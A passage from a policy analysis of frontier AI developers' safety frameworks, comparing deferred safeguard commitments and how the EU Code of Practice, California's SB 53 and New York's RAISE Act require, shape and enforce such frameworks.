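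These problems make small differences between companies' scores unreliable. They weaken the general finding less, because no developer scored above half under any of the four headings. But Stelling and colleagues deliberately set an ambitious standard for a young industry, so a score of 18 per cent doesn't mean that a company has done 18 per cent of what it reasonably could.

### Learning or accountability

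Stelling and colleagues suggest that the two sides may want frameworks for different purposes. A company can use a framework to learn, recording its current approach and changing it as its understanding improves. Deferring details may be appropriate in that case. Deferral is a much more serious fault if the framework is meant to hold the company accountable, because outsiders need to judge whether the company is prepared and has kept its word. Stelling and colleagues find that current frameworks are better suited to learning, but leave open which purpose frameworks should serve.

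Karnofsky and the readers who say that Anthropic broke a promise disagree partly because they see the original policy's purpose differently. He calls it a first version, treating it as a tool for learning, while they had understood it as a means of accountability.

But a company also needs written rules in order to learn, so this doesn't settle whether deferral is acceptable. Anthropic wrote down its ASL-3 safeguards and capability thresholds and tried to apply them, and so learned that the safeguards were feasible and the thresholds were more ambiguous than expected. It had far less to test at ASL-4. Deferral also works against Karnofsky's hope that company policies would be a testbed for regulation, because lawmakers can't borrow safeguards that nobody has described.

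Accountability doesn't require every detail in advance. Magic's clause on dangerous-capability tests sets a fixed trigger and requires a halt, so it is more useful for holding a company to its promise than a long list of measures that the company "may" adopt.

A company could try to serve both purposes by separating its experimental plans from its firm promises. Anthropic's 2026 policy partly does this, but it puts its strictest standards among the recommendations for the whole industry, so Anthropic isn't committed to meeting them on its own. This may be an honest account of what one company can do, but it leaves open what happens if a model needs those standards before the rest of the industry has agreed to them.

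### Which premises outsiders can check

To test the claim that early rules go wrong, outsiders can compare old frameworks with what developers later needed. The evidence so far is thin, because few developers wrote detailed safeguards long before using them. Anthropic's ASL-3 is the clearest example, and it gave mixed results. Each developer that writes its rules early adds another case, even if the rules turn out to be poor.

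Outsiders can also run simple tests to check whether a model is well below a threshold, but only if it has been released. They can partly check whether a developer will notice a threshold in time. If the developer publishes its warning levels and test dates, anyone can calculate whether the schedule leaves enough time, but only someone with access can confirm that staff ran the tests properly and reported the results honestly.

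The claim that the developer will then act rests mostly on trust. Past conduct is some guide, but Anthropic's record is mixed, xAI's is poor, and neither of the Nova models that Amazon evaluated tested Amazon's promise. A developer could reduce the need for trust by giving an outside body the power to confirm that a trigger has occurred, and by promising not to weaken the default afterward.

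## What the law requires to be written in advance

Since 2025, lawmakers have begun to replace some of that trust with legal duties. The European Union and California now expect the most advanced developers to have a framework, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Only the EU's rules call for developers to describe the safeguards for each level of danger before a model reaches it. California and New York mainly require a developer to describe its approach and then follow that description, which may commit it to very little.

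### The EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, dated 10 July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Act itself requires these developers to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. Developers that don't sign the code must show in some other way that they do these things.

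Microsoft and Amazon had signed the whole code by August 2025, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the Commission's list of signatories from that month. All three have therefore accepted the code's rules on frameworks.

Signatories must define risk tiers, which are much like capability thresholds. The tiers for each systemic risk must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks the code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft would therefore need to define measurable tiers for the two risks it added without criteria in February 2026, unless it has already given regulators a fuller version of its framework.

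Signatories must also describe the safeguards they would need at each tier, though only at a "high level". A tier with nothing written for it, like G42's fourth level, would clearly fall short. Amazon's list of possible measures might pass, because the European Commission doesn't define how much detail a high-level description needs. The code does require the safeguards themselves to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks.

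For security, a signatory must name the kinds of attacker it intends to stop, taking into account the abilities it expects its models to have. Microsoft's published plans for critical models do not specify this.

The code also requires the developer to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain its assumptions.

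Regulators get lead time from a forecast, but they also need to know how long the safeguards will take. Under the code, before releasing a model, a signatory reports how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and which new safeguards it plans for more advanced versions. It doesn't have to estimate when those safeguards will be ready. A regulator could therefore learn that a developer expects to reach the next tier in eight months, but not that its security work will take a year.

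By default, signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a margin for error. They must also act if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. These requirements go further than Amazon's framework, which restricts only deployment.

The code still lets a developer put off defining higher tiers, because it needs only one tier above its current model. It could define the next tier each time it reaches one, as Anthropic planned to do with its safety levels. But the developer has to specify safeguards as well as abilities, so a gap like the one at ASL-4 would be harder to defend.

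Much of this work may stay out of public view. Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. xAI adopted the code's terms in June 2026 without publishing the tiers behind them. It would have to show those tiers to the AI Office, but outsiders may still have nothing to check.

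### California and New York

The governor signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its rules on frameworks apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Microsoft and Amazon easily pass the revenue test, so their status depends on how much computing power they have used. xAI evidently expected the law to cover it, since its December 2025 framework adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk. A start-up like Magic could train a very capable model and still fall outside the framework rules because its revenue is too low.

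A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of model weights, internal governance and the risks of internal use. That wording is broad enough to include a statement such as "we will choose safeguards when a model nears a threshold."

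New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers models developed, deployed or operating in New York. It has the same size limits as California's law and lists almost the same ten subjects, but the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one.

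New York's wording is probably stricter, because a company can't describe in detail how it handles something it hasn't worked out. But it could still describe in detail a committee that will choose its safeguards later. The RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, which may settle whether that is enough.

The two states also cover fewer dangers than the EU. Their list of catastrophic risks leaves out harmful manipulation. It includes cyberattacks only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so a framework could apparently omit the risk of a model helping human hackers, which is one of the three dangers Amazon tracks.

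The table compares the three sets of rules using the five elements of a complete deferred commitment.

| Element | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | The developer's approach to thresholds | The same subject, in detail |
| Safeguards | A high-level description for each tier | The developer's approach to mitigations | The same subject, in detail |
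| Deadline | Framework confirmed at least two weeks before the model's release | None for unfinished parts; a review every year | None for unfinished parts; a review every year |
| Person responsible | An allocation of responsibility for each risk process | Internal governance practices | The same subject, in detail |
| Default | No development, release or use unless the risks are acceptable | None | None |

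Neither state requires a developer to hold back a dangerous model. The developer must explain how it reviews its safeguards when deciding on release, but it can still release the model. If the developer has promised a halt in its framework, however, that promise is enforceable because the developer must comply with the framework. Amazon's bar on deployment began as a voluntary commitment but now has legal force in California if Amazon meets the size thresholds.

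### A weak filter under each law

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue has this sentence in its framework: "If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, we will apply appropriate safeguards before release." A model reaches the threshold, and the developer adds a filter. Outside testers get past the filter in 30 of 100 attempts, and the developer releases the model anyway.

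The developer has probably broken its promise in the ordinary sense of the words, because a filter that fails almost a third of the time isn't an appropriate safeguard against a weapon of mass destruction. But this would be hard to prove in court. The developer did add a safeguard before release, its managers can testify that they considered it appropriate, and the framework contains no figure to contradict them. California's attorney general, the only person who can sue for the penalty, would need experts to explain what an adequate filter can do and evidence of what other developers achieve. It would help that courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to serve its purposes. The case would still weaken as the filter improved, and might fail if only 3 in 100 attempts got past the filter.

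Suppose the developer had written, "Before release, outside testers must fail in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts to get past the filter." At the measured rate, testers would succeed about 300 times in 1,000, when the framework allows at most one success. The attorney general would need only the framework, the test results and the release date to show a violation. The developer could dispute whether 100 attempts were enough to measure the rate, but that would hardly help, because it had promised to establish a far lower rate before release.

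California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, so a single release might count as one or several. If it counts as one, the maximum fine is 0.02 per cent of this developer's annual revenue, or less than two hours' revenue. The same maximum applies to breaking the vague promise, but the developer is much less likely to pay it.

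The developer could also get into trouble through what it publishes about the release. When it releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to summarise its risk assessments, their results and the steps it took to follow its framework. If it claims that the filter "adequately reduces the risk", the attorney general could argue that the statement was materially misleading. The developer would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but internal emails about the 30 failures would undermine it. If the developer reports the failures honestly, customers and journalists can judge the filter for themselves.

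New York would treat the two promises in much the same way, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Against a developer that made the vague promise, its attorney general could also claim that the developer never described its safeguards in detail.

In Europe, the vague promise protects the developer less. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the AI Office can demand the developer's documents, run its own tests on the model and require corrections. The Office can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer, 3 per cent would be $150 million. The legal question would be whether the developer had adequately reduced the risk, regardless of how it had defined "appropriate".

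### Do the penalties reward vagueness?

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own rules, so the easiest way to comply is to write rules that are hard to break. A developer could conclude that every number in its framework is a liability. A promise to finish a document within three months, like the one xAI missed in May 2025, could now lead to a fine, while a promise to update it "periodically" almost certainly couldn't. The law would also give developers a reason to put off writing safeguard standards, because they can't violate a standard they haven't written.

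Some events fit this argument. In the first six months after SB 53 took effect, Microsoft dropped its definition of "frontier capabilities", Anthropic moved its strictest safeguards into recommendations for the industry, and xAI deleted its only numeric limits. But Anthropic gave competition as its main reason, and xAI had already changed "would" to "may" in August 2025, before the governor signed the law. Developers also have other reasons to avoid specific promises, including embarrassment and the cost of a halt. A $1 million fine adds little to these for a company with at least $500 million in revenue. Lawsuits also bring bad publicity and legal costs, so the law probably discourages specific promises more than the fine alone would, but nobody has measured the effect.

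Lawmakers weakened the penalties before the laws took effect, which gave developers less reason to comply but also less reason to keep their frameworks vague. California lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's amendment cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

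Several provisions discourage vague frameworks. Both states can fine a large developer for failing to publish a compliant framework, as well as for violating one. Both define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. An attorney general could argue that "we will apply appropriate safeguards" is not a protocol, because an engineer couldn't follow it. That reading seems fair, though a court would have to weigh it against the loose word "approaches" in California's law.

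SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish its new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, including one that removes detail. If the law covers xAI and the deletion of xAI's limits was material, the company owed a justification, and Zhu did not find one. xAI could reply that the new framework's general remarks on uncertainty are enough. Whether they are would depend on how specific a justification must be.

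Read literally, the 30-day period would let a developer loosen a standard on Monday, release a model under the new version on Tuesday and publish the change almost a month later. The report it must publish with the model would probably reveal some of this, since it has to cover how the developer followed its framework. Staff could reveal more, because SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. They might know, for example, that managers had described a filter as inadequate before calling it "appropriate" in public.

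These provisions help most against a developer that misleads people or retreats from an earlier standard. They help less against one that was vague from the start and describes its weak safeguards honestly, because California has no minimum standard that such a developer would fail.

Martino Lena sees a related problem in Europe. She argues that the AI Office has to enforce the law using definitions that developers largely choose, including what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when testing can stop. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The code already requires signatories to justify their risk criteria and to explain to the AI Office why each model's risks are acceptable, so they must disclose some of these choices to it. The taxonomy would be more useful to everyone else, because they can't compare two companies'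 definitions of acceptable risk if both are confidential.

New York could reduce developers' incentive to leave out targets without changing its law. Its new office could issue a rule that describing safeguards "in detail" means stating, for each threshold, what result they must achieve and how the developer will test for it. Omitting a target would then be as risky as missing one. Developers could still choose their own targets, and a cautious lawyer would recommend easy ones, but outsiders could at least see and criticise them.

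### Enforcement and guidance up to December 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models released before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, 24 days before the duties began, so it qualifies for the extra time.

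The AI Office began with formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first of them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Office sent one set, on safety and security, to some of the most advanced developers. These requests covered protection of the models, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

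The answers to the safety questions could expose missing safeguards, but Mondaq doesn't list unfinished frameworks or undefined risk tiers among the questions' subjects. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate a model itself. By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that the requests didn't mean the Commission had found a violation.

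The European Commission's guidance *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets a related duty, to put someone in charge of each risk. A framework must describe who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. xAI's two sentences on governance would probably score poorly on the Commission's detailed checklist for this description.

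The AI Office has also restricted clauses that let a developer count only the danger its model adds to that already posed by rivals' models. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, which covers a July 2026 meeting with signatories, the Office said developers may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence and procedures. This limits developers' ability to fill a gap late by borrowing a weaker standard from competitors. Neither piece of guidance sets a deadline for developers to replace phrases like "appropriate safeguards" with something specific.

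New York can't enforce its framework rules until January 2027. In California, outsiders can learn little about compliance unless the attorney general sues, because incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the state's emergency services office and the attorney general will publish annual anonymised summaries of incidents and employees' reports.
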